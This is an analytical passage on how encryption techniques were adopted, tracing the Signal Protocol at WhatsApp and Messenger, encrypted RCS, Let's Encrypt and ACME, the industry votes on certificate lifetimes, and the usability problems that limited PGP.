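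The best inside account of an adopter's decision comes from Alec Muffett, the lead engineer for adding end-to-end encryption to Messenger in 2015 and 2016. His *On the Pros and Cons of the Signal Protocol for End-to-End Encryption* describes a project that began without a formal plan. Muffett's manager in Facebook's security team suggested that he try to encrypt Messenger, so he and a few colleagues started adding code to the app. Its product managers eventually asked what they were doing, which led to a meeting with David Marcus, the executive in charge of Messenger.

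As Muffett understood it, Marcus felt pressure from Telegram, a rival app with an optional encrypted mode, and from WhatsApp, which was about to encrypt everything by default. WhatsApp's change would make Messenger look worse, even though Facebook owned both apps. Marcus wanted an optional mode like Telegram's, mainly for marketing. He also wanted Facebook's engineers to write the cryptography themselves, because he thought the mode would reach users sooner that way.

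Muffett refused. He had spent more than 20 years telling people not to invent their own cryptography, and he knew that WhatsApp had chosen the Signal Protocol. His team used the same code library as WhatsApp and brought in people from Signal to advise them. Senior managers complained of "unnecessary complexity", and Muffett spent many late calls shielding his engineers from them.

This account makes independent invention very unlikely in Messenger's case, because the engineers reused existing code and knew where it came from. Competition led Facebook to offer some kind of encryption, but the company chose the Signal Protocol because it was respected, already worked, and had a stubborn engineer insisting on it. Without Signal, Messenger would probably still have had an encrypted mode in 2016, but a weaker one.

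WhatsApp's role fits the adoption rule in which each adopter adds to the pressure on the rest. But the pressure Marcus felt came from two large messaging services. Signal had few users, and it influenced Messenger mostly through WhatsApp, which had a huge share of the market.

Muffett wrote this after French police arrested Telegram's founder in 2024, about eight years after the events, and his account gives him a central and flattering role. Marcus may remember it differently. But Muffett had little reason to exaggerate Signal's importance, since he argues in the same article that the world should not depend on one protocol and that Signal's will eventually need replacing. He also doesn't claim that his work made encryption the default. That required a company-wide change of direction, which Mark Zuckerberg ordered later.

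### A standard built by running code

Open Whisper Systems never submitted its protocol to a standards body. In *Standardising by running code*, Ermoshina and Musiani (2019) investigated how it still became a de facto standard, one established by wide use without formal approval. They followed the field for three years, first surveying 30 encrypted messaging apps, then attending events, reading online discussions and conducting 52 interviews with developers and users. The article draws in particular on six of those interviews, with developers of apps based on Signal.

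Researchers found that developers reversed the usual order of standard-setting. A team first builds something that works. Others reuse it in their own apps, and each new use tests the design under different conditions. Documentation follows if enough people ask for it, and formal approval comes much later or not at all. Wire, a commercial messenger, built its own version of the protocol, called Proteus. The Matrix project reused parts of it in a library called Olm, and smaller apps such as Conversations used it through a draft standard called OMEMO.

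Many of the developers preferred this order because they distrusted formal standards bodies. Michael Rogers, who leads work on the messenger Briar, said that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had become slower and more adversarial as more corporate money arrived. The lead developer of Matrix said his team wanted a stable design before submitting anything to a standards body.

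The protocol also changed what developers expected of one another. OMEMO's inventor told Ermoshina and Musiani that forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key, was now simply good practice because Signal and WhatsApp both had it. Even OTR changed in response, adding features in its fourth version that were meant to improve on specific weaknesses in Signal.

The interviews are good evidence of how these developers saw the protocol, and the existence of Proteus, Olm and OMEMO supports what they said. The interviews are much weaker evidence of why large companies adopted it. The research team found most of the developers through existing contacts, and people who had already built on Signal were likely to think well of its design. The article quotes nobody who made the decision at WhatsApp or Google, and no developer who considered the protocol and rejected it.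 Ermoshina and Musiani also took part in the field they studied, one of them as a usability researcher for a messaging app. This gave them access to debates outsiders would have missed, but it may have influenced which debates they thought were important.

### Licences, missing documents and paid help

Signal's code was public, but its licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish the source of the whole program. Chris Ballinger, a developer of the app ChatSecure, told Ermoshina and Musiani that this was why Facebook, Google and WhatsApp signed large licensing agreements, which let them keep their own source code secret. Companies may sell GPL software if they publish its source, so Ballinger overstated the restriction when he also said that the GPL ruled out commercial products altogether.

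A developer can avoid a code licence by writing new software from a published specification. For years, though, the Signal Protocol had no complete specification. Marlinspike and Perrin dated their description of the prekey exchange 4 November 2016 and placed it in the public domain. Perrin (2016) announced the other main document in *Double Ratchet spec* on 20 November, more than seven months after WhatsApp had finished its work. Matthew Hodgson, the lead developer of Matrix, believed that Open Whisper Systems had delayed partly to keep the freedom to change the protocol and partly because an undocumented design was worth more as intellectual property. He thought pressure from projects like his had helped get the documents published.

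The lack of a specification caused a legal dispute between Marlinspike and Wire. Alan Duric, Wire's chief technology officer, said he had offered to pay Marlinspike to review Wire's version of the protocol. By his account, Marlinspike asked for $1.5 million and threatened to sue, Wire sued over the threat, and both sides then dropped their claims. Wire kept its version. Ballinger explained that without a specification, developers had to read Signal's source code, so Marlinspike could claim that what they wrote was a derivative of his own work.

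Ermoshina and Musiani also heard a more sympathetic explanation of Signal's caution. Its team worried that outsiders would implement the protocol badly and that a fixed standard would make it harder to repair flaws quickly. Similar concerns arose in a dispute over LibreSignal, an unofficial version of the app that avoided Google's services. Ermoshina and Musiani's later book chapter, *Centralised architectures as informal standards for ‘control by design’*, says that Marlinspike told LibreSignal's developers to stop using Signal's name and servers. The developers ended the project in November 2016.

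The history of internet protocols suggested open licensing as one condition, and Signal met it only partly. Its licensing restrictions seem to have mattered little to the largest adopters. The chapter puts WhatsApp's payment for the protocol at $1 million, based on a rival developer's claim, but even several times that amount would have been trivial beside the $22 billion that Facebook paid for WhatsApp. A $1 million bill would have mattered more to a smaller company such as Wire.

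The money also bought adopters help from the people who understood the protocol best. WhatsApp's engineers worked with Open Whisper Systems for almost two years, and Messenger's team consulted people from Signal. Their help probably made successful deployment much more likely, because software that was secure in a small app still had to work on old Nokia phones and for a billion users. But selling expertise also gives an inventor a reason to leave the documentation thin, which slows down everyone who can't afford the help.

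### Would encryption have spread without Signal?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents showed how widely the agency collected private communications, and technology companies had to win back their customers' trust. The Next Web (2014) linked WhatsApp's announcement to the demand for encryption that followed. Even Whittaker, Signal's president, who might be expected to emphasise the protocol's merits, says that the disclosures drove its use by other companies. The disclosures help explain why several companies wanted encryption at around the same time, but not why so many chose the same design, particularly when Telegram, Threema and Wickr all built their own.

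WhatsApp's founders were unusually receptive to encryption. Marlinspike thanked Brian Acton by name in 2014, and Acton later lent Signal a large sum. Jan Koum, the other founder, said that protecting private communication mattered a great deal to him. *Whatsapp Adopts 'Signal' Protocol For Complete End-To-End Encryption*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested that this was probably why the work could continue under Facebook. The purchase may otherwise have been an obstacle, since Facebook earned its money from advertising based on what it knew about people.

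Peter Sunde, a founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay who was developing his own encrypted messenger, gives a less flattering account in the book chapter. He says WhatsApp first tried to buy his protocol, and that its chief executive saw encryption as a response to complaints in the media. According to the chapter, WhatsApp then turned to Signal, and encryption raised WhatsApp's sale price from $19 billion to $21 billion. The dates don't support the claim about the price. Facebook announced the purchase in February 2014, about three months before the joint work with Open Whisper Systems began, and it paid mostly in shares, so the price could change before the deal closed. Sunde also had reason to resent WhatsApp for choosing a competitor's design. Even so, if he is right that WhatsApp approached him first, the company was already looking for encryption and might have found it elsewhere.

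Apple's history also weakens the case for Signal as the sole cause. Apple launched iMessage with its own end-to-end encryption in 2011 (Fleishman, 2026, *Is your secure iMessage conversation actually secure?*), two years before both the Snowden disclosures and the Signal Protocol. A large company could therefore decide to encrypt its users' messages by default without a small nonprofit showing it how.

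Signal probably had a large effect on the quality of encryption and a smaller, less certain effect on how many people got any. It probably also brought adoption forward, because a company that wanted encryption could start from tested code. Public alarm, willing founders, working code and expert help all arrived within about three years, so this one case cannot show which of them was necessary. OTR offers a rough comparison. It had been available since 2004 and was sound enough for Signal to build on, yet it never reached a mass audience. But OTR lacked both a design suited to phones and a public alarmed by Snowden's disclosures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

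### What the adopters left out

End-to-end encryption does not hide metadata, such as who writes to whom, when they write, and who is in their address books. Signal has tried to collect as little of this as possible, but the larger services that adopted its protocol mostly haven't copied those efforts.

Whittaker and Lund give examples of Signal's privacy techniques that competitors have mostly not adopted. Signal encrypts profile names and photos so that its own staff can't see them. More than six years after Signal announced this, they knew of no competitor that had done the same. When someone outside a user's contacts calls, Signal routes the call through its own servers to hide the user's internet address, which almost no competitor does. This is expensive. Calls account for about $1.7 million of the $2.8 million Signal spends on bandwidth each year.

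According to Whittaker and Lund, other mainstream apps still lack another of Signal's protections, and cost is a less convincing explanation for this omission. Since 2017, Signal has let people find friends who use the app without revealing their address books to Signal. At its peak this took nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and hardware have since cut that to about ten servers, even though the service handles more traffic, and the running cost is now tiny by the standards of Meta or Google.

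The more likely obstacle is the value of the data. WhatsApp had not built its business on the information it lost by encrypting messages, but a map of who knows whom is useful for recommending contacts, catching spammers and, for an advertising company, learning about its users. Giving up that map is part of the safety tax even if the software is free, much as retailers who keep their cage-free pledges lose the larger margin they could have earned. Whittaker and Lund have an interest in the contrast because they speak for an organisation that competes with these companies and asks the public for donations, but their examples are specific enough for a competitor to dispute.

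One developer told Ermoshina and Musiani that an observer who watched encrypted traffic entering and leaving Signal's servers could work out much of who was talking to whom. They also found that many users wrongly believed Signal made them anonymous.

### Texting between Android phones and iPhones

For years, texts between Android phones and iPhones had no end-to-end encryption unless both people installed an app such as WhatsApp or Signal. Apple encrypted iMessage between its own devices, and Google Messages used the Signal Protocol between Android phones, but messages between the two systems went by SMS and later by its replacement, RCS.

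On 11 May 2026, Apple and Google began to close this gap. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) says that encryption is on by default and will reach new and existing conversations over time. Users need iOS 26.5 on the iPhone and the latest version of Google Messages on the Android phone. They also need a carrier that supports encrypted RCS (Klosowski, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, 2026). A lock icon shows when a conversation is protected.

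Infosecurity Magazine's *End‑to‑End Encrypted RCS Messaging Arrives Across iPhone and Android* reports that the new system uses Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard the IETF published in 2023, rather than the Signal Protocol. Ermoshina and Musiani traced the connection between MLS and Signal while MLS was still a draft. Its designers said they had drawn on lessons from four earlier designs, including OTR and Signal's Double Ratchet. MLS keeps the main goals that Signal made normal: it works when the recipient is offline, protects old messages if someone steals a key, and can recover security afterwards. It also keeps the practice of publishing keys in advance.

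MLS mainly adds efficiency in large groups. If every pair of people had a separate encrypted connection, a member of a 1,000-person group would have to send 999 updates to replace a key. MLS arranges the group's keys in a tree, so the same change takes about ten updates in good conditions.

Signal therefore influenced cross-platform texting indirectly. A committee that drew on several traditions wrote the standard that Apple and Google share, and the two companies did not take Signal's code or hire its staff for the purpose. Muffett had predicted that a committee would not produce Signal's replacement. He may still be right about messaging apps, since WhatsApp doesn't yet use MLS for its main service, but the two companies that make nearly all phone software have now chosen a committee's design for ordinary texting.

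Encrypting RCS has been slower than encrypting WhatsApp, where one company could act alone. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, published the specification for this in March 2025, and Apple soon promised to support it. Android Authority later found signs in test software that only four carriers, all non-American, were preparing for encryption and that none of them had turned it on yet. Every carrier has to take part, but its customers get most of the benefit. Multicast, the failed system for sending one stream to many receivers, had a similar problem with the owners of internet routers.

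Coverage was still uneven in late 2026. Google announced in September that three Japanese carriers supported encrypted RCS between Android phones and iPhones, according to ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026). In South Korea, KMUG's *아이폰과 안드로이드 사이의 초록색 말풍선, 언제 암호화될까?* (2026) warned in November that a carrier's support for RCS did not mean it supported encryption. An iPhone shows encrypted RCS, unencrypted RCS and plain SMS in the same green bubbles, so users have to look for the lock icon.

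Other developers can also build on the shared standard. In *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app*, Sharma (2026) reported in November that GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, had a working prototype that exchanged encrypted messages with both Google Messages and iPhones. The app will rely on some Google software at first, and later versions will work only with carriers that support them.

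## Measured adoption: Let's Encrypt and website encryption

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority run by a small American nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). It announced its plans on 18 November 2014, the same day that Open Whisper Systems announced its work with WhatsApp. Outsiders can measure its reach much better than Signal's, because public logs record the certificates it issues and browser makers publish the share of pages that load over HTTPS.

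### The barrier in 2015

In 2015, between 55% and 70% of the pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser were unencrypted. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) blamed the cost and trouble of getting a certificate. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single name, from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. A certificate covering all of a site's subdomains averaged $766. Browsers treated every basic certificate the same way, so a higher price didn't give visitors more protection. StartCom had given free certificates to noncommercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, which became a problem when a serious software bug called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace theirs.

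Installing a certificate was also hard work. A site's administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the web address, pay, wait, and then configure the server. Even when the authority issued the certificate at once, installation often took over an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the process a year or so later. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

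A bank could absorb these costs, but the owner of a small blog often couldn't justify them. Many small sites also used hosting companies that either offered no encryption or expected customers to supply their own certificates. The safety tax was therefore heaviest, relative to their budgets, for the sites least likely to have encryption already.

Josh Aas heads ISRG, and most of his coauthors helped create Let's Encrypt, so their explanation of its success is an insider account. Their measurements are more independent because they come largely from public logs, internet scans and browser data.

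### How ACME works

Let's Encrypt replaced the manual work with a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). A program on the website's server, called a client, deals directly with the authority's computers. To get a certificate for example.com, it goes through these steps:

1. The client creates a pair of keys for its account and registers the public one with the authority.
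2. It sends an order listing the names the certificate should cover, in this case example.com.
3. The authority replies with a random value, called a token, and a list of tests it will accept as proof of control.
4. In the most common test, the client puts the token in a file at a set address on example.com.
5. The authority fetches that address over the web. If it finds the right file, it accepts that the account holder controls the site.
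6. The client sends a formal request containing the site's public key, and the authority returns a signed certificate.

ACME has no separate procedure for renewal. The client simply asks for a new certificate before the old one expires.

A site can also prove it controls its domain by adding a token to its Domain Name System (DNS) records. Let's Encrypt requires this method for certificates that cover all subdomains. In a 90-day period in 2019, sites used a file on the web server for 86% of successful tests and DNS for 13%.

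These tests prove only that an applicant controls a web address. A criminal who registers a misleading address can get a certificate for it, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS. The tests can also fail. In 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén showed that an early version of one test let customers of some hosting companies obtain certificates for other customers' sites. Let's Encrypt disabled that version immediately and later replaced it.

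Let's Encrypt certificates have always lasted 90 days by default, even when other authorities sold ones that lasted a year or more. Aas and colleagues explain that few people want to renew certificates by hand every quarter, so the limit encourages them to automate. Ninety days is still long enough for someone with unusual equipment to renew manually. A short lifetime also limits the harm from a stolen site key, which matters because browsers don't reliably check whether an authority has cancelled a certificate.

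The limit doesn't seem to have caused many lapses. In 2019, 2.2% of the Let's Encrypt sites among the million most popular had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites. The second figure also includes less popular sites, so the comparison may overstate the difference.

Let's Encrypt could give certificates away only because it issued them automatically; it had just 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Hosting companies, in turn, could automate certificates for millions of customers because they didn't have to pay for each one.

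### What it needed from established companies

A certificate is useless if browsers don't trust the authority that signed it. Browser and operating system makers keep lists of trusted authorities, and a new authority can wait years before most devices have a list that includes it. ISRG first tried to buy an already trusted key from an existing authority, which would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. It made a few offers but never bought one.

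In October 2014, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs Let's Encrypt, signed an agreement with IdenTrust, a certificate authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust cross-signed Let's Encrypt's key, meaning it signed that key with its own, so any browser that trusted IdenTrust would also accept certificates from Let's Encrypt. In a review of the service's first ten years, ISRG (2025) acknowledged that it could not have launched Let's Encrypt without IdenTrust. Let's Encrypt didn't gain direct trust from all the major browser and operating system makers until August 2018.

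The cross-signature let a website switch to Let's Encrypt without waiting for browsers to change. DANE, a rival design published in 2012, lacked this advantage. It puts a site's key in the internet's address directory and relies on DNSSEC, which Ozment and Schechter expected to spread. Browsers and sites each had reason to wait for the other, and in 2019 DANE still had almost no users on the web.

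Established organisations also paid for the work. The first sponsors were Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), the network companies Cisco and Akamai, EFF, and IdenTrust itself. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, when corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding. Several founders worked at Mozilla while they built the service. Although Let's Encrypt began with no customers, it had allies among the companies that decide which certificate authorities browsers trust.

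### How far it spread

Aas and colleagues measured its growth in four ways, mostly using data from January 2019.

| What they measured | Where the data came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over HTTPS, from all authorities | Google's reports from Chrome on different kinds of device | 30–45% in 2015, 72–95% in 2019 |
| Certificates | The authority's own records and public certificate logs | 538 million issued; 91 million still valid, or 57% of all valid certificates |
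| Popular sites with HTTPS | Scans of the internet, matched to a ranking of popular sites | Let's Encrypt served 5% of the top 1,000, 20% of the top 100,000 and 35% of the top million |
| Secure connections | Reports from people using the test version of Firefox | 3.6%, fourth among known authorities |

Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates than all its rivals combined, but its certificates secured fewer than one in 25 of the connections that Firefox reported. On these figures, the average certificate from another authority secured roughly 35 times as many connections as one from Let's Encrypt. People make most of their connections to a small number of very popular sites, and until mid-2019 none of the top 100 used Let's Encrypt. More than 83% of the top 100 had certificates for which the authority had also checked the organisation's identity documents. Let's Encrypt doesn't offer these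 certificates because a person has to check the documents.

Let's Encrypt had mostly reached small sites, often through their hosting companies. About 200 of these companies had built it into their services by 2019. cPanel, a program that hosts use to manage customers' sites, obtained certificates for about half of all the names Let's Encrypt covered. The network behind the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator held 27% of the covered names that were publicly reachable. Many site owners probably never made a decision about encryption.

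The count of certificates shows how many sites can afford encryption, including small sites run by bloggers and local organisations, whose readers may need privacy as much as anyone. The share of connections better shows how much of people's browsing Let's Encrypt protects directly. A company that cited only the certificate count would exaggerate its effect on the average user.

ISRG's annual report (2025) stated that the number of websites Let's Encrypt serves had risen from 492 million to 762 million in a year, and that it had issued more than seven billion certificates in all. That total includes renewals, so it grows quickly even when the number of sites doesn't. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found Let's Encrypt certificates on 60.7% of all websites in January 2026. Its share of certificates issued was 54.5% in June, according to TechnologyChecker's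 *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026*.

The share of pages that load over HTTPS has grown much less. In Firefox it is close to 95% in the United States but has stayed at around 80% worldwide for years. ISRG suspects that much of the unencrypted remainder is traffic inside private networks. It attributes the recent growth in certificates essentially to growth in the web as a whole. But the web is unlikely to have grown by half in a year, so some of the new sites probably switched from other certificate authorities.

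### How much of the change did Let's Encrypt cause?

Encryption was already spreading before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let's Encrypt* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023) reported that 27% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS in 2013 and 78% in 2023. ISRG's annual report gives 39% when Let's Encrypt started. If these figures are comparable, the share rose by 12 percentage points in a little over two years without Let's Encrypt. At the same pace, it would have reached 80% in about 2023. ISRG's ten-year review says the rise from below 30% to around 80% took about five years, which suggests that the share reached that level around 2019.

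The difference of about four years is a very rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that changed after 2015, including Let's Encrypt. Growth might have slowed without Let's Encrypt, because the sites that could switch most easily probably switched first. But it might also have accelerated, because browser makers were putting more pressure on sites in those years.

Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. By the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of those had been new to encryption, other authorities must have supplied more than 11,500 of the sites that switched. The true number is probably much higher, because 75% of the long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another authority.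 Across the whole web, most Let's Encrypt users were new to HTTPS, so its effect was probably much greater among small sites.

Browser makers gave site owners another reason to switch to encryption. By 2019, Chrome, Firefox and other browsers were displaying warnings on unencrypted sites instead of only showing a reassuring symbol on encrypted ones. This gave browser makers power over site owners. A shop without encryption could stay online, but its customers would see a warning.

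Browser makers also made some powerful features, which web developers want, available only on HTTPS sites. Kerschbaumer, Braun and two colleagues, all at Mozilla, write in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025) that this helped put pressure on site operators. They call the launch of Let's Encrypt a very important milestone, but they also credit a setting that lets a site tell browsers to use only encrypted connections. They are less certain about search engines, which they say "presumably" helped by favouring encrypted sites. Their study mainly aimed to measure HTTPS use and the tools that upgrade connections, not to divide the credit for past growth.

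Users seem to have applied little pressure. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million Firefox users had turned on a mode that warns them before loading any unencrypted page, and about a third of those later turned it off. As with encrypted messaging, most people got protection because a company made it the default.

The effects of the warnings and the free certificates are hard to separate because each made the other more effective. Aas and colleagues point out that browsers could start warning about unencrypted sites only once HTTPS was widespread. Before then, the warnings would have appeared on most of the web, and people might have learned to ignore them. Free certificates also made the warnings easier to defend, since site owners could no longer object that compliance cost $178 a year. If Let's Encrypt made browser makers more willing to act, it also deserves some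 credit for the adoption of HTTPS by popular sites that bought their certificates elsewhere.

Hosting companies played a similar part by turning encryption on for their customers. Most hosts could not have afforded to do this at the old prices. But Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had included free encryption for all its customers since 2014, so some hosts might have found another cheap supplier if Let's Encrypt had never existed.

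The Snowden disclosures cannot have inspired the project. Its two founding teams, one of them at Mozilla, were already working on automatic certificates in 2012, and they joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first newspaper reports. The disclosures may still have made sponsors more generous and site owners more interested in encryption. They might also explain part of the growth between 2013 and 2015, but the page-load figures don't show how much of it came from the disclosures and how much from other events in those years.

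Let's Encrypt therefore probably caused a large part of the growth in the number of encrypted sites, but its own certificates account for a much smaller part of the growth in encrypted browsing. Its indirect effect, through browser makers and hosts, could be larger than either of these effects but is the hardest to measure.

### Rivals adopt ACME

Unlike Signal, Let's Encrypt became the largest supplier, so much of its success came from winning users directly. It did this without taking over the paid market. Four years after its launch, the five large sellers had not copied its most popular feature and charged the same as before or more, with an average price of about $185.

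Even a very large certificate authority can't make the web's certificates secure alone. Browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority they trust, so an attacker can look for the most careless one. Aas and colleagues write that security improves only when all authorities do a better job. Let's Encrypt's methods could therefore protect everyone only if its competitors adopted them too.

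ACME did spread. The team submitted it to the IETF, which published a revised version as a formal standard in 2019. Google (2020) described Let's Encrypt's focus on automation as "foundational" to the increase in encryption. Google (2023) called ACME the de facto standard for managing certificates and opened its own free ACME service to anyone with a Google Cloud account. The service had already issued more than 200 million certificates in a trial. Smaller commercial authorities also saw a business opportunity. eMudhra's *Embracing the Future* promoted the company's own ACME service and credited ISRG with the protocol.

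Chrome's security team surveyed the certificate authorities that the browser trusts between December 2022 and January 2023. The team reported on the Chromium Blog that authorities offering ACME accounted for more than 95% of certificates, and estimated that 58% of all certificates relied on ACME. Entrust (2023), a commercial authority, cited a Google survey in which 58.3% of the authorities did not offer ACME. Both results can be true because a few very large authorities issue most certificates.

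Although many of Let's Encrypt's competitors had deployed ACME, it was probably not yet the normal way for their customers to get a certificate. Let's Encrypt alone held 57% of valid certificates in 2019. If its share was similar four years later, it accounted for most of the certificates that relied on ACME. A second survey found that authorities issued more than 80% of certificates with some kind of automation, so many customers were using other automated tools.

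In 2023, Chrome announced rules that require any certificate authority applying for its trusted list to offer automatic certificates. Chrome prefers ACME but accepts alternatives, and site owners may still get certificates manually. A new authority therefore doesn't have to copy Let's Encrypt exactly, but it can no longer rely entirely on the manual methods that were common in 2015.

Another technique spread from Let's Encrypt to Google and then into the industry's rules. Attackers can sometimes redirect internet traffic so that a certificate authority checks a fake copy of a site. One such attack caused losses of about $2 million. Let's Encrypt responded by checking each site from several places at once, which makes a local attack much less likely to succeed. When Google introduced its own version, it credited Let's Encrypt with the first large-scale use of the method. The team that manages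 Chrome's list of trusted authorities later led the work to make the method compulsory. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, every organisation that voted supported the rule. The team bases its case on research from Princeton University, so Let's Encrypt was not the only source of the idea, but it had shown that the method could work for millions of sites.

### The fight over certificate lifetimes

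The rules for certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and companies whose software relies on certificates, mostly browser makers. A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the authorities that vote for or against it and more than half of the browser side. The forum's records show how Let's Encrypt's competitors responded over eight years to the idea of shorter certificate lifetimes.

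In February 2017 a Google engineer proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 398 days, with Aas as one of two endorsers. Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to vote for the proposal, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). A milder limit of 825 days passed the following month in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017). Google tried again for a limit of about a year in 2019, with endorsements from Apple and Let's Encrypt. Every voter on the browser side supported CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), but most authorities opposed it. Under CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the maximum will fall in stages to 47 days by March 2029.

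| Vote | Proposed maximum | Authorities for and against | Browser side for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1 and 24 | 2 and 2 | Failed |
| September 2019 | About a year | 11 and 20 | 7 and 0 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25 and 0 | 4 and 0 | Passed |

DigiCert, GlobalSign, GoDaddy and Comodo (since renamed Sectigo) all voted against a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes in 2017. In 2025, all four voted for a 47-day limit, about half the limit that Let's Encrypt set for itself in 2015. Sectigo was one of the proposal's endorsers.

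Browser makers probably influenced the certificate authorities more than Let's Encrypt's example did. After the 2019 defeat, Apple announced that it would limit certificates to about a year anyway. The certificate management company Venafi credits this with driving the industry's reduction in 2020. Although authorities could outvote Apple in the Forum, they couldn't sell certificates that failed on iPhones. In March 2023 Google published a plan for a 90-day maximum and said it might introduce the limit through a vote or its own policy. TechRadar's *90-day SSL certificates are coming* took this as a sign that Google was prepared to act alone. DigiCert (2023) was still questioning whether 90 days was the right next step. By 2025, authorities could expect some reduction whether they voted for it or not, and the Forum's schedule at least gave them four years to prepare.

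Some authorities also had a commercial reason to change sides. Customers who must replace certificates every few weeks need automation, which an authority can sell them. eMudhra, which was promoting its ACME service, supported the shorter limit in both 2019 and 2025.

Apple's 2025 proposal doesn't mention Let's Encrypt, which is also missing from the list of voters. The proposal's main arguments are that the information in certificates goes out of date and that systems for cancelling them don't work well enough. But a rule like this would have been very hard to defend if nobody had shown that ordinary sites could renew so often. Let's Encrypt had shown this with 90-day certificates for nearly ten years, on hundreds of millions of sites. In *The First Reduction in Their History*, the security researcher Helme (2026) credits Let's Encrypt's launch with starting to establish the 90-day certificate.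 It seems most plausible that Let's Encrypt made the change practical and browser makers then required it.

The new limit has drawbacks that Let's Encrypt's voluntary one did not. Site owners who disliked 90-day certificates could buy longer-lasting ones elsewhere, but soon nobody will be able to. TWCA, a certificate authority that abstained in 2025, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but considered the last step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. In a statement that Helme reproduced, it warned that sites unable to automate might give up HTTPS altogether, which would leave their visitors without encryption.

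Let's Encrypt now has to follow the Forum's rule too, and is shortening its certificate lifetimes along with the rest of the industry (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, 2025). Its default certificate lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days in 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026). Site owners who want shorter lifetimes can already choose six-day certificates.

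## Security and privacy techniques that stalled or were withdrawn

Signal and Let's Encrypt both offered adopters working code, but their success doesn't prove that working code helps a technique spread. Testing that requires counting the techniques that failed too. Suppose engineers released 100 security techniques, 90 of them with working code, and ten became normal practice, including nine that had working code. The success rate would be one in ten with or without working code. But anyone who studied only the successes would think working code was close to essential, because nine of the ten had it.

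PGP and DNSSEC have had limited use for decades, most websites ignored Do Not Track, and Meta withdrew encryption from Instagram. These cases can show that a condition isn't enough by itself to get a technique adopted. Because they are well-known cases rather than a random sample, they can't show how much a condition improves the chances of adoption.

### PGP: encryption that users had to manage

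In 1991, Phil Zimmermann created PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing email. It played a major part in the political fights over encryption later that decade and still has a high reputation among activists and journalists, according to *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019). The open standard OpenPGP lets other developers write compatible software.

PGP uses pairs of public and private keys, as the Signal Protocol does, but it leaves most of the work to the user. Before Alice can write to Bob, both of them have to set up PGP, and Alice has to find Bob's public key and check that it is really his. She then encrypts the message with that key and signs it with her own private key. She also has to publish her public key so that Bob can reply, and back up her private key, because without it she can't read the messages people send her.

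Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether ordinary email users could sign and encrypt messages. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of consumer software. All twelve participants had experience with email and at least some college education, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Participants had 90 minutes, the manuals and a short lesson in the email program, and an experimenter answered their messages as the colleagues.

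Only four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, including one who seemed to think the software had encrypted it automatically. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt, seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the messages. Another created a new key pair for each colleague instead of getting the keys they already had. Two of the four who succeeded did so only after fairly explicit hints from the experimenter, so even the one-third success rate overstates how well participants did on their own.

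A later test had an even worse result than the small twelve-person study. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), ten pairs of people tried to exchange encrypted email using Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail, and only one pair succeeded. Mailvelope had an average rating of 4.6 out of five stars from 242 users, perhaps because most people who rated it already understood PGP.

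Nobody runs PGP centrally, so its users are hard to count. *Secure Email* (Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 60% of the email users surveyed didn't know that encryption like PGP existed and had never tried it. Yet 78% wanted to be sure that nobody else could write email in their name, which digital signatures can help with.

The most likely reason PGP failed is that it required ordinary people to manage keys. Cryptographers who designed later protocols seem to have reached the same conclusion. Ermoshina and Musiani write that one of these designers' main motives was to make keys easier to exchange and check.

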